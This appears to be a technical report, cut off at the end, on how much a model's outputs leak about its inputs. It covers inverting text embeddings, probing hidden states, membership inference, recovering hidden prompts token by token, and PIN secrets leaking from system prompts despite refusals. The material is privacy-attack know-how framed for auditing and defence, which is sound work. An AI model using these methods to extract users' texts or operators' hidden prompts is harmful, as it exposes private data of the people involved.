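# How much a model's outputs reveal about its inputs

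## What a model gives out and what counts as a leak

A trained model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a conversation, into an output, such as a label, a set of scores, a long vector of numbers or a piece of text. Outputs often carry much more information about the input than the model's task needs, sometimes enough to rebuild the input. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, the colour of the sofa in a photograph would be extra information of this kind. Research on information leakage tries to measure how much extra information outputs carry.

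The surplus matters mostly because people share outputs more widely than inputs. A company may guard its customers' documents closely but send vectors computed from them to an outside search service because it assumes nobody can read the vectors.

### One input, several outputs

Take a photograph and a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of images in 1,000 classes. The network passes the pixels through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state. The last layer turns the final hidden state into 1,000 raw scores, the logits, one per class. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

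p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Finally, the system reports the class with the highest probability as the label. No step can add information about the photograph (the data processing inequality), but some steps lose much more than others. Softmax loses almost nothing, because the only change to the logits that leaves the probabilities the same is adding one constant to all of them. Keeping only the top class discards nearly all the information.

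A text encoder outputs a single vector, called an embedding, rather than scores for a set of classes. According to *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020), the encoder looks up a vector for each word, passes the sequence through a neural network to get one hidden state per word, and then averages the hidden states or keeps the last one. The embedding has the same length however long the text is. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, returns 1,536 numbers by default for either a greeting or a page. Training pushes texts with similar meanings towards nearby vectors, so a search engine can find relevant documents by looking for close neighbours.

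A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a hidden state, then one logit for every token in its vocabulary, then probabilities. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The user normally sees only the drawn text, but each probability distribution depends on the whole context. That context includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the user may never see.

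### Counting the surplus in bits

The entropy of a quantity, H, is the average number of bits needed to pin it down. The mutual information between an input X and an output Z is the drop in uncertainty about X once an observer has seen Z:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Now let Y be the correct answer to the task. If the model computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, the total splits in two:

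I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The term I(Y;Z) is the task information. The term I(X;Z|Y) is the residual information, which is what the output still reveals about the input to someone who already has the correct answer. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, derive the split by expanding I(Z;X,Y) in two ways and noting that the correct answer has no further influence on the output once the input is fixed.

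Papers use different terms for these quantities, so it is safer to compare them by formula than by name. Fischer and Alemi use "residual information" in the sense given here, while Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call the same quantity "superfluous". *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) calls it "redundant" and uses "residual" for I(X;Y|Z), the task information that the output does not retain.

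A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, and carries that much only if all classes are equally likely. Suppose a collection holds 1,024 different photographs of each class, all equally likely. Identifying one photograph then takes log₂ 1,024,000 ≈ 19.97 bits. A perfectly accurate label provides 9.97 of them, all task information. If no two photographs produce exactly the same 1,000 logits, the logits provide all 19.97 bits. The extra 10 bits are residual, because task information can't exceed 9.97 bits however many scores the classifier returns. Real photographs vary in far more ways than this, and 1,000 scores stored at 32 bits each occupy 32,000 bits, though that is only a loose upper limit on the information they carry.

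Even a label alone can carry residual information if the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other 999 classes. The label still carries about 10 bits about the photograph, but only about 7.3 of them are task information. The other 2.7 bits are residual information from the errors. For example, a husky that the classifier labels a wolf probably looks like a wolf.

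What counts as a leak depends on how the task is defined. Defining the task is easy for a classifier, but a text encoder has no agreed target Y. An auditor has to choose one, such as which documents answer which queries, before "more than the task needs" has a definite meaning.

Mutual information also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which carry plenty of information about the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. They propose instead measuring how much information a restricted family of predictors can extract. Processing can create usable information in this sense, as decryption does.

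For an auditor, this means that a successful attack shows the least that a model leaks, while a failed one may only show that the attack was weak. Dosovitskiy and Brox's method recovered colours and textures from an image classifier's logits, but a viewer could identify the object in only about half of the published examples. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later trained a stronger image generator on logits. Its reconstructions could pass for the originals at a quick glance, though they lost left-right orientation and the exact number of objects. The logits therefore contained detail that the earlier method had failed to recover.

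### Four questions an auditor can ask

Inversion means rebuilding a model's input from its output, and a model trained to do this is called an inverter. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents an inverter called vec2text, which guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess. In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

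An observer can learn one attribute of an input without reconstructing the rest. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces by gender, using photographs of 500 people. A second classifier, given the network's last hidden state, identified the person 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always guessing the most common person.

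Membership inference means working out whether a model's developer used a particular record to train it. This can do harm even when the record's contents are already known. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where taking part implies having the illness. Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership test, because a useful test must rarely report that a record was used when it wasn't.

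A model's output can leak hidden context even when the two are unrelated. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, and told it to keep the PIN secret. They then asked it for ten random even numbers. In 77.2% of cases, they could tell from a single list which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt, compared with 20% by chance. They call this subliminal leakage. A model can refuse to disclose a secret and still leak it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret code, but the researchers' decoders still measured a leak.

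In this report, inversion, attribute inference and subliminal leakage concern inputs at the time of use. Membership inference usually concerns training data, though it can also concern documents in a model's prompt. The literature does not keep to this division. NIST's taxonomy defines reconstruction and attribute inference as attacks on training data, so two papers can use the same term for harm to someone whose photograph is in the training set and harm to someone whose photograph the model is classifying. The remedies also differ, because deleting a person's record from the training set does not protect the embedding of a message they send later.

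### Saying who the observer is

Answering any of these questions requires specifying the observer. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker sees, may query, and knows beforehand.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, assume an attacker who has obtained stored embeddings and knows which encoder produced them. The attacker cannot see the source text or the encoder's internals, but can send other texts to the encoder through its public interface and train an inverter on the resulting pairs of texts and embeddings. These assumptions are fairly easy to meet. Morris and colleagues calculated that embedding five million 70-token documents cost $35 at 2023 prices.

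The attacker in the PIN experiment sees much less, only the finished lists of numbers, but knows much more. The attacker has the model's weights, knows at least approximately how the prompt is worded, and knows that the secret has four digits. The method needs the weights to compute how probable the observed list would be under each candidate PIN. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored Qwen's lists with a different model, accuracy was much lower. It would therefore overstate their findings to say that secrets leak from replies alone.

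Labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" are a poor substitute for stating what an attacker is assumed to know, and definitions of "white-box" differ. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Song and Raghunathan use it for one who knows the architecture and parameters, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use it for one who knows the weights and the prompt template.

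| Output | What it contains | Who typically sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One class | The end user |
| Probabilities | One number per class or per vocabulary token | Customers of a service that returns confidence scores; anyone running a downloadable model |
| Logits | The raw scores behind the probabilities | The operator; anyone running a downloadable model |
| Embedding | One fixed-length vector per text or image | The application's developer; the company hosting the vector database; anyone who breaks into it |
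| Sampled text | The tokens drawn | The user, and anyone who receives the text afterwards |
| Hidden state | One vector per layer, and per position in a text | The operator; the cloud half of a model split between device and server; anyone running a downloadable model |

Embeddings and hidden states deserve the most suspicion, because engineers sometimes share them specifically to protect privacy. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* describes a firm that sends its database host only vectors, which look like random numbers. In a split model, a phone runs the early layers on a photograph and passes on a hidden state so that the photograph stays on the device.

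### Reading an attribute with a probe

The standard tool for attribute inference is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states or embeddings. Song and Shmatikov follow a typical procedure. They run inputs with a known attribute through the model, train the probe to predict the attribute from the resulting vectors, and test it on vectors from inputs not used in training.

Choosing the baseline takes the most judgement. In the face experiment, gender, which is the task itself, already narrows down who the person is, but only slightly. Someone who knew the gender and always named the most common man or the most common woman would be right at most 2.84% of the time, twice the 1.42% for blind guessing, so nearly all of the 33.65% accuracy is beyond what gender alone would allow. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalises this comparison by training one probe on the baseline information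 together with the vector and another on the baseline alone, then subtracting the second probe's performance from the first's.

A probe can also find patterns in noise. To check for this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. The best probes read the digits with roughly 80% accuracy on average, compared with 13.5% for probes trained on shuffled labels and 10% by chance. This shows that the PIN is present in the hidden state, but not how much of it reaches the text a user sees.

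The amount of leakage measured also depends on the strength of the probe. Song and Shmatikov extracted far more information about an attribute from representations trained to conceal it than earlier work had. They point out that the earlier work used logistic regression, a weaker classifier than their neural network.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Text inversion studies commonly use four measures of how close the reconstructed text is to the original. Exact match is the share of inputs recovered in full. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words in the reconstruction that also occur in the original, so it rewards correct order. Token F1 ignores order and equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of reconstructed words that appear in the original and recall is the share of original words recovered. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between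 the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

An example from Morris and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. The original sentence says that the glass artist Nabo Gass was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen, Germany. On its second correction, vec2text produced nearly the same sentence, but gave the date as 18 August and the town as "Egeland". The cosine similarity was 0.99. If we count whole words and ignore punctuation, 13 of the 16 reconstructed words are correct and 13 of the 15 original words were recovered, which gives a token F1 of 84. BLEU on the same words is about 57, and exact match is zero. The next correction fixed the date and town and lacked only a comma, and its cosine similarity was again 0.99.

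This is to be expected from an encoder trained to put texts of similar meaning close together. Two biographical notes that differ only in a birthday and a small town mean nearly the same thing for search, but those details are what matter in a privacy audit. Cosine similarity is popular with attackers because it is the only one of the four measures they can compute without the original text. An auditor has the original, so they don't need to rely on it.

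Grading an attack on the quantity it was built to maximise is also risky. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, searched for text whose embedding lay close to the target, then passed the results to a correction model that never saw the target. On one encoder, the correction raised token F1 from 38 to 53 but lowered cosine similarity from 0.97 to 0.94, so cosine similarity alone would have ranked the better reconstruction lower.

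Exact-match scores depend on the rule for what counts as a match. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions from text-embedding-3-small under a rule that ignores capitals and strips white space. A stricter rule might lower that figure, and also ignoring punctuation might raise it.

Exact match can also understate the harm. Morris and colleagues inverted embeddings of clinical notes in which other researchers had inserted fake names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' full names. If the concern is leaked names, counting the recovered names is a better measure. *ALGEN* (2025) does this by running software that detects people, places and organisations on both the original and the reconstruction.

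A count of recovered names doesn't show whether the attacker got them from the embedding, since a language model can fill in much of a routine clinical note without seeing the embedding. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) therefore compares the probabilities that the attacker's model gives to the original words with and without the embedding, and counts only the difference as a leak from the embedding.

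## Working out how much about the input an output can hold

An auditor can calculate an upper limit on how much an output reveals about the input before trying any attack. The first step is to count the different values the output can take, because an output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

### Counting texts and vectors

If a text encoder has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, identifying one token takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, so identifying a 32-token passage takes at most 479 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288 bits, about 26 times as many. The embedding is easily big enough to identify the passage, so vec2text's 92% exact recovery at that length is less surprising than it first looks.

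At 14.97 bits per token, a 12,288-bit vector can hold about 12,288 / 14.97 ≈ 821 tokens. There are more possible 822-token texts than possible vectors, so at least two of those texts must share a vector. An 8,192-token document can need about 122,600 bits, ten times what the vector can hold.

Almost all of those possible texts are gibberish, though, and real text is much more predictable. Suppose a good language model can predict the next token in a document to within 3 bits on average, which is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. An 8,192-token document then carries about 24,600 bits rather than 122,600, and the vector has room for about 4,096 tokens of such text instead of 821. The whole document would fit only if its tokens averaged 1.5 bits or less. Auditors can replace the assumed 3 bits with a figure for their own documents by running a language model over them and averaging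 −log₂ of the probability it gives to each actual token. This can only overestimate the true entropy, because a better model would predict the text better. The number of bits per token also varies widely around the average. A routine letter may carry very few bits per token, while a random password inside it carries nearly the maximum.

These calculations give only an upper limit on how much an output can hold about the input. A vector of 768 identical numbers also takes up 12,288 bits. Whether a model uses that space is a separate question, and there is a proof for one important family of models.

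### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which read a prompt from left to right and compute a hidden state at each position. The state at the last position determines the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different last-position states in such models, a property called injectivity. If it holds, the last-position state Z leaves no uncertainty about the prompt X, so H(X|Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) = H(X).

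The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Write θ for all the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the last-position state, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide when h(θ) = 0, so the task is to find out how many settings of the weights make h zero.

Each part of the network (matrix products, softmax, normalisation, a smooth activation function such as GELU) is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a power series. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. For example, a polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere.

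A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off everything except the token and position embeddings. If they first differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the token from that position to the end. So for any given pair, the colliding weights have measure zero. There are finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, and therefore finitely many pairs, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero. Developers draw a model's starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so the probability of drawing weights that make any two prompts collide is zero.

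Training by gradient descent can't move a region of weights that has volume into the collision set in any finite number of steps. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes, is zero only on a set of measure zero. A region that has volume therefore still has volume after each step. The same argument applies to training on small batches of data.

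"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the starting weights. It does not mean that a few unusual prompts collide in every model. Someone who sets the weights by hand can easily create collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem also has conditions that real training does not always meet. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) reworks the proof layer by layer and lists several. The activation function ReLU has a kink at zero, so it falls slightly outside the formal argument. Clipping gradients and training in low precision, both common practices, can invalidate the step about volumes. The proof also does not cover image classifiers or text encoders that read in both directions.

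### Searching for collisions

The theorem gives no minimum distance between states. The states of two prompts could differ by too little for any computer to register, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as two states matching in every coordinate to within roughly one part in 100,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The closest pairs they inspected in that model and in Mistral-7B were nearly identical pieces of Python code, typically differing only in blank lines at the end.

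Randomly chosen prompts are an easy test because few of them resemble each other. For a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs for each of the two models, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma3-1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but not GPT-2 Small, whose 50,257 tokens would give only about 12.6 billion pairs in total. The difference hardly matters, since either search covers a negligible share of the possibilities. GPT-2 alone has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts.

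A third experiment is more relevant to residual information. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model's next token was "dog" every time, but the last-position states were all distinct. The smallest distance between any two final-layer states was 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 in Mistral-7B. The state therefore still reflects which passage the model was given, even though the passage makes no difference to the answer.

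### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

An injective function can still be very hard to invert, as encryption is for anyone without the key. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an algorithm called SIPIT, which relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that position.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the hidden prompt is "green red". The attacker has the model and the two leaked states, one per position. With made-up states of two numbers each, the search looks like this:

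| Position | Words already known | State if next word is "red" | If "green" | If "blue" | Leaked state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| 2 | green | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.3) |

The attacker first runs the model on each word alone. Only "green" reproduces the first leaked state, so the first word is "green". The attacker then runs the model on "green red", "green green" and "green blue", and "green red" reproduces the second leaked state.

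This takes at most six runs, compared with nine for trying every two-word prompt. The gap grows quickly with prompt length. A 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 checks, or about a million, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for trying every prompt. SIPIT usually takes far fewer, because it uses the gradient of the mismatch to decide which tokens to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the algorithm didn't rely on English being predictable. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT also recovered every token of 100-token prompts on GPT-2 and of 10-token prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On Llama it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

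By the usual rule of thumb, a hundred successes in a hundred trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's state comes close to the leaked one, and only then looks for a real token nearby, whereas SIPIT repeatedly snaps its guess to a real token and checks it. With 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 nearby candidates to check, their method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They credit the larger number of candidates, but more steps clearly helped too, since 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%.

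In their own comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the continuous search recovered 96% at best and took 30.6 seconds per token.

The paper's analysis of the errors is more useful to an auditor than its method. When the search picks a wrong token, the model's state no longer matches the leaked one, and the mismatch grows at every later position. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. An attacker can therefore tell whether a reconstruction is right without seeing the original. The errors also fall mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas, whose embeddings lie close together. The search recovers names, technical terms and digits more reliably. An exact-match score can therefore understate the danger of this attack, since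 it counts a missing "of" as much as a missing surname.

The best evidence for long prompts comes from *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rebuilt a 4,112-token medical consultation from the hidden states at a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a token F1 of 86.88. Like SIPIT, this attack uses the model's weights and the states at all positions. They also trained an inverter that doesn't need the weights, only examples of texts with their hidden states. It reached a token F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. These results matter directly for split models because they send the states of every position to a server.

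### When only the last state leaks

SIPIT cannot start from the last state alone, because without the earlier states an attacker cannot confirm the first token before moving on to the second. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) describes SIPIT as rebuilding the prompt from a single last-position state, but Nikolaou and colleagues explicitly leave that problem to future work. Their theorem implies that only one prompt could have produced that state, but it does little to help an attacker find the prompt.

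In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested a trained inverter in which a small network translates a single last-position state into the input format of a second language model, which then writes out the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the inverter scored between 45 and 64 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap similar to token F1, depending on the models. Performance collapsed when they trained on states paired with unrelated texts, so the second model wasn't just producing plausible Wikipedia sentences.

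The inverter's scores fell as texts got longer, from about 60 at 8 tokens to 36 at 64 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues describe the last state as an information bottleneck, but a lack of raw capacity can't explain the drop at these lengths. A state in this model has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while 64 tokens from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 need at most 1,086 bits. More likely, the state holds the missing words in a form that this inverter couldn't decode. The inverter recovered the topic better than the wording, and on clinical summaries it sometimes invented details, including an implausible body mass index.

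Even a rough estimate of the last state can reveal something about the prompt. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held an electromagnetic probe next to a Raspberry Pi running Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and estimated the state from the signal. An inverter trained on 2.7 million pairs of prompts and states then produced text close in meaning to the prompt, and this text included the sensitive keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every prompt asked the model to repeat that keyword, and the researchers measured the state just as the model was about to output it. The keyword is therefore task information, which the state had to encode for the model to follow the prompt. The paraphrased instruction is better evidence of a surplus, but still weak, because all the test prompts followed the same pattern.

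### Rounding and noise

The theorem treats states as vectors of real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round these numbers, so the counting argument applies again. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, but the 65,536 bits in its last state can distinguish all possible prompts only up to about 3,860 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a last state. Nobody has found such a pair in normal use, and there is no reason to expect one among the prompts people write.

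How far rounding can move a set of states without merging any two depends on the margin m, the smallest distance between any two of them. Von Strauss proves that the exact limit is m/2. No two states can meet if each moves by less than that, but the closest two can land on the same point if states may move farther.

This gives a simple rule for rounding. Suppose a system rounds each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d × δ/2. That stays below m/2 as long as

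δ < m / √d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d = 64. The smallest final-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.62. With that distance as the margin, any step below 0.0097 is safe for the prompts they tested. A larger step doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the rule is based on the worst case.

Von Strauss then rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prompts drawn from 100,000 film reviews and web pages. Rounding to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was fairly crude. It used a single scale per layer, set by the largest number in that layer, so one extreme value made the steps coarser for all the others. A more careful scheme might well produce fewer collisions.

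Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4-bit models and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights, not the states. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, which can still compute distinct states in full precision. Rounding the states directly merges any that round to the same values. To judge how much a "4-bit" system leaks, one therefore needs to know which numbers it rounds.

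The 4-bit states also shouldn't be treated as private. The 1,713 pairs involve at most 3,426 prompts, and every other prompt in the sample had a unique state. When two prompts do collide, the attacker still has only two candidates.

Adding random noise can do more, because it can move states much further than m/2. Bell trained an inverter that recovered 94% of GPT-2 text prefixes exactly from clean states at all positions, but none from states with one type of noise added. That noise also disturbs the model's predictions, so the result doesn't show that a system can have both privacy and accuracy.

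### From the last state to the text a user sees

A language model computes its logits from the last state as a matrix product, z = Wh, where h is that state after a final normalisation. In Llama-3.2-1B, h has 2,048 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, one per token. If the 2,048 columns of W are linearly independent (full column rank), anyone who has W and all the logits can solve for the state:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

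In that case the logits carry exactly as much information about the prompt as the normalised state does. Most of them are redundant, because 2,048 well-chosen logits determine h, which in turn determines the other 126,208.

Probabilities are nearly as useful as logits. Their logarithms equal the logits minus a constant shared by all of them, which adds one unknown to solve for. This works unless some change in the state would raise every logit by the same amount, because that would leave the probabilities unchanged.

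The normalisation step discards information such as the overall scale of the state, so it could in principle map two prompts to the same result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) addresses this possibility by extending the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues to the next-token probabilities. The argument is the same, except that the example weights must also give the two prompts different top-scoring tokens. Like the original theorem, the extension assumes unlimited precision. In practice, researchers have trained inverters that recover many prompts from these probabilities.

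The large loss of information about the input happens when the model picks a token. In the lazy dog experiment, identifying one of 10,000 equally likely passages takes 13.3 bits. The last state provides all 13.3 bits, since no two passages produce the same state, but a user who sees only the model's top choice, "dog", gets none of them.

Random sampling reveals a little about the prompt, because different prompts give slightly different probabilities, which an observer can estimate from repeated draws. But telling a probability of 0.50 from 0.51 takes around 10,000 draws, enough to make the difference about two standard errors. A long reply contains many draws, each from a distribution that depends on the prompt, so hidden context can leave traces in unrelated text.

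### Turning a success rate into bits

The chain from prompt to state to logits to token illustrates a general rule, the data processing inequality. If Z depends on the input X only through H, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;H)

The proof expands the information that H and Z jointly carry about X in two ways: I(X;H) + I(X;Z|H) = I(X;Z) + I(X;H|Z). The term I(X;Z|H) is zero because Z adds nothing about X once H is known, and I(X;H|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;H).

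*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the rule to numerical records described in words. A model that sees only the description can't learn more about the record than the description contains. For an auditor, the rule is most useful when applied to an attacker's guess, which depends on the input only through the output the attacker observed. The output must therefore contain at least as much information about the input as the guess does.

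Fano's inequality turns this into a number. Suppose the input is one of M candidates, and the attack names the wrong one with probability e. Then

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − H_b(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). To see why, imagine correcting the attacker's guess. Telling them whether it is right takes H_b(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, naming the right candidate among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. The uncertainty that remains after the attack can't exceed this total.

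The PIN experiment of Bhardwaj and colleagues had five possible secrets and an accuracy of 77.2%. If all five were equally likely, H(X) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The error rate of 0.228 gives H_b ≈ 0.77, and 0.228 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.46. A single list of ten numbers therefore carried at least 2.32 − 0.77 − 0.46 ≈ 1.09 bits about the secret on average. At the chance rate of 20%, the formula gives a lower bound of zero.

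The bound becomes much weaker when the candidates are far from equally likely. Vec2text's 8% failure rate on 32-token passages lowers the bound by 0.08 × 479 ≈ 38 bits, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens as a candidate whenever the attack fails. If real passages carry 3 bits per token, or 96 in total, the embedding must hold at least 57 bits about them. If they carry only 1.2 bits per token, the bound is zero, even though the attack succeeds just as often. An auditor who controls the test can avoid this problem by planting secrets drawn uniformly from a short list. The auditor should also use the upper end of the confidence interval for e, since a small sample can make an attack look more reliable than it is.

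An attack that assigns a probability to each candidate input, instead of making a single guess, often gives a tighter bound. The auditor averages −log₂ of the probability that the attack assigned to the true input and subtracts this average from H(X), which again gives a lower bound on I(X;Z).

The same score leads to the definition of usable information that Xu and colleagues proposed for observers with limited computing power. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(X|Z) be the lowest average score that any member of the family achieves when it sees Z, and H_V(X) the lowest it achieves without seeing Z. Then

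I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z)

Suppose half the patients in a dataset have diabetes. Without the embeddings, the best prediction is 50% for everyone, which has a log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average log loss of 0.4 bits when given the embeddings, then they contain 0.6 bits of information about the diagnosis that linear probes can use. A larger family of predictors might extract 0.9 bits. If the family includes every possible predictor, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information.

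As decryption shows, usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so it can increase from one layer of a network to the next. Zhao and colleagues recovered the most text from layers 10 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, and less from layer 5. This may be partly because the middle layers represent the text in a form that is easier to read. But the last position also collects information from earlier positions at each layer, so its state at layer 10 can hold more about the prompt than its state at layer 5. An inverter's score at each layer can't separate these two explanations.

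## Rebuilding an image from a classifier's scores

Researchers use the phrase "model inversion" for two attacks. In the first, the attacker picks a class and produces a picture of a typical member. If each class of a face recogniser is a person, the attacker searches for a face that the model confidently labels as the chosen person, which may show roughly what someone in the training data looks like. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) cites papers by Fredrikson and colleagues from 2014 and 2015 as early examples of this attack. In the second, the attacker tries to rebuild a particular photograph from its scores, and this is the only one of the two that measures how much an output reveals about its input.

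### Searching for an image, or training a decoder

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the network's response matches the one they want to invert. Their method looks for the image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ(x) is the network's response to x and Φ₀ is the target. The term R(x) is a crude description of what photographs look like, which penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight.

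They tried this on 100 photographs and a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The 1,000 scores were the easiest layer to match. The remaining mismatch averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' scores. With a much smaller λ it fell to 5.3%, but the images then barely resembled anything natural. A huge number of images, most of them not photographs, produce nearly the same scores, so a close match in scores is little evidence of a close match in pixels. Even with the larger λ, the image rebuilt from a photograph of one flamingo showed several flamingos of different sizes.

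Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn AlexNet's scores back into images, minimising the squared error between the original and reconstructed pixels. The reconstruction with the lowest expected error is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the scores. Suppose a pixel's red value is 200 in half of those photographs and 0 in the rest. Guessing 100 gives an expected squared error of 10,000, while guessing 0 or 200 gives 20,000. The decoder therefore blurs details that the scores don't determine. It still recovered colours and the rough positions of large objects, which Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers had lost. Training the decoder requires enough pairs of photographs and scores, but not the classifier's weights.

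A follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), added a discriminator to reduce the blur. The discriminator was trained to distinguish real photographs from reconstructions, and the decoder was trained to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real. The images became sharper, but a decoder trained this way has to produce one plausible version even where the scores are consistent with several.

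### A generator that takes logits

BigGAN, an image generator, normally takes a class label and some random numbers. Teterwak and colleagues replaced the label with the 1,000 logits. Their generator computes x̂ = G(z, ε), where z is the logit vector and ε is 120 random numbers, and the logits adjust its normalisation layers throughout. The discriminator gives an image x the score

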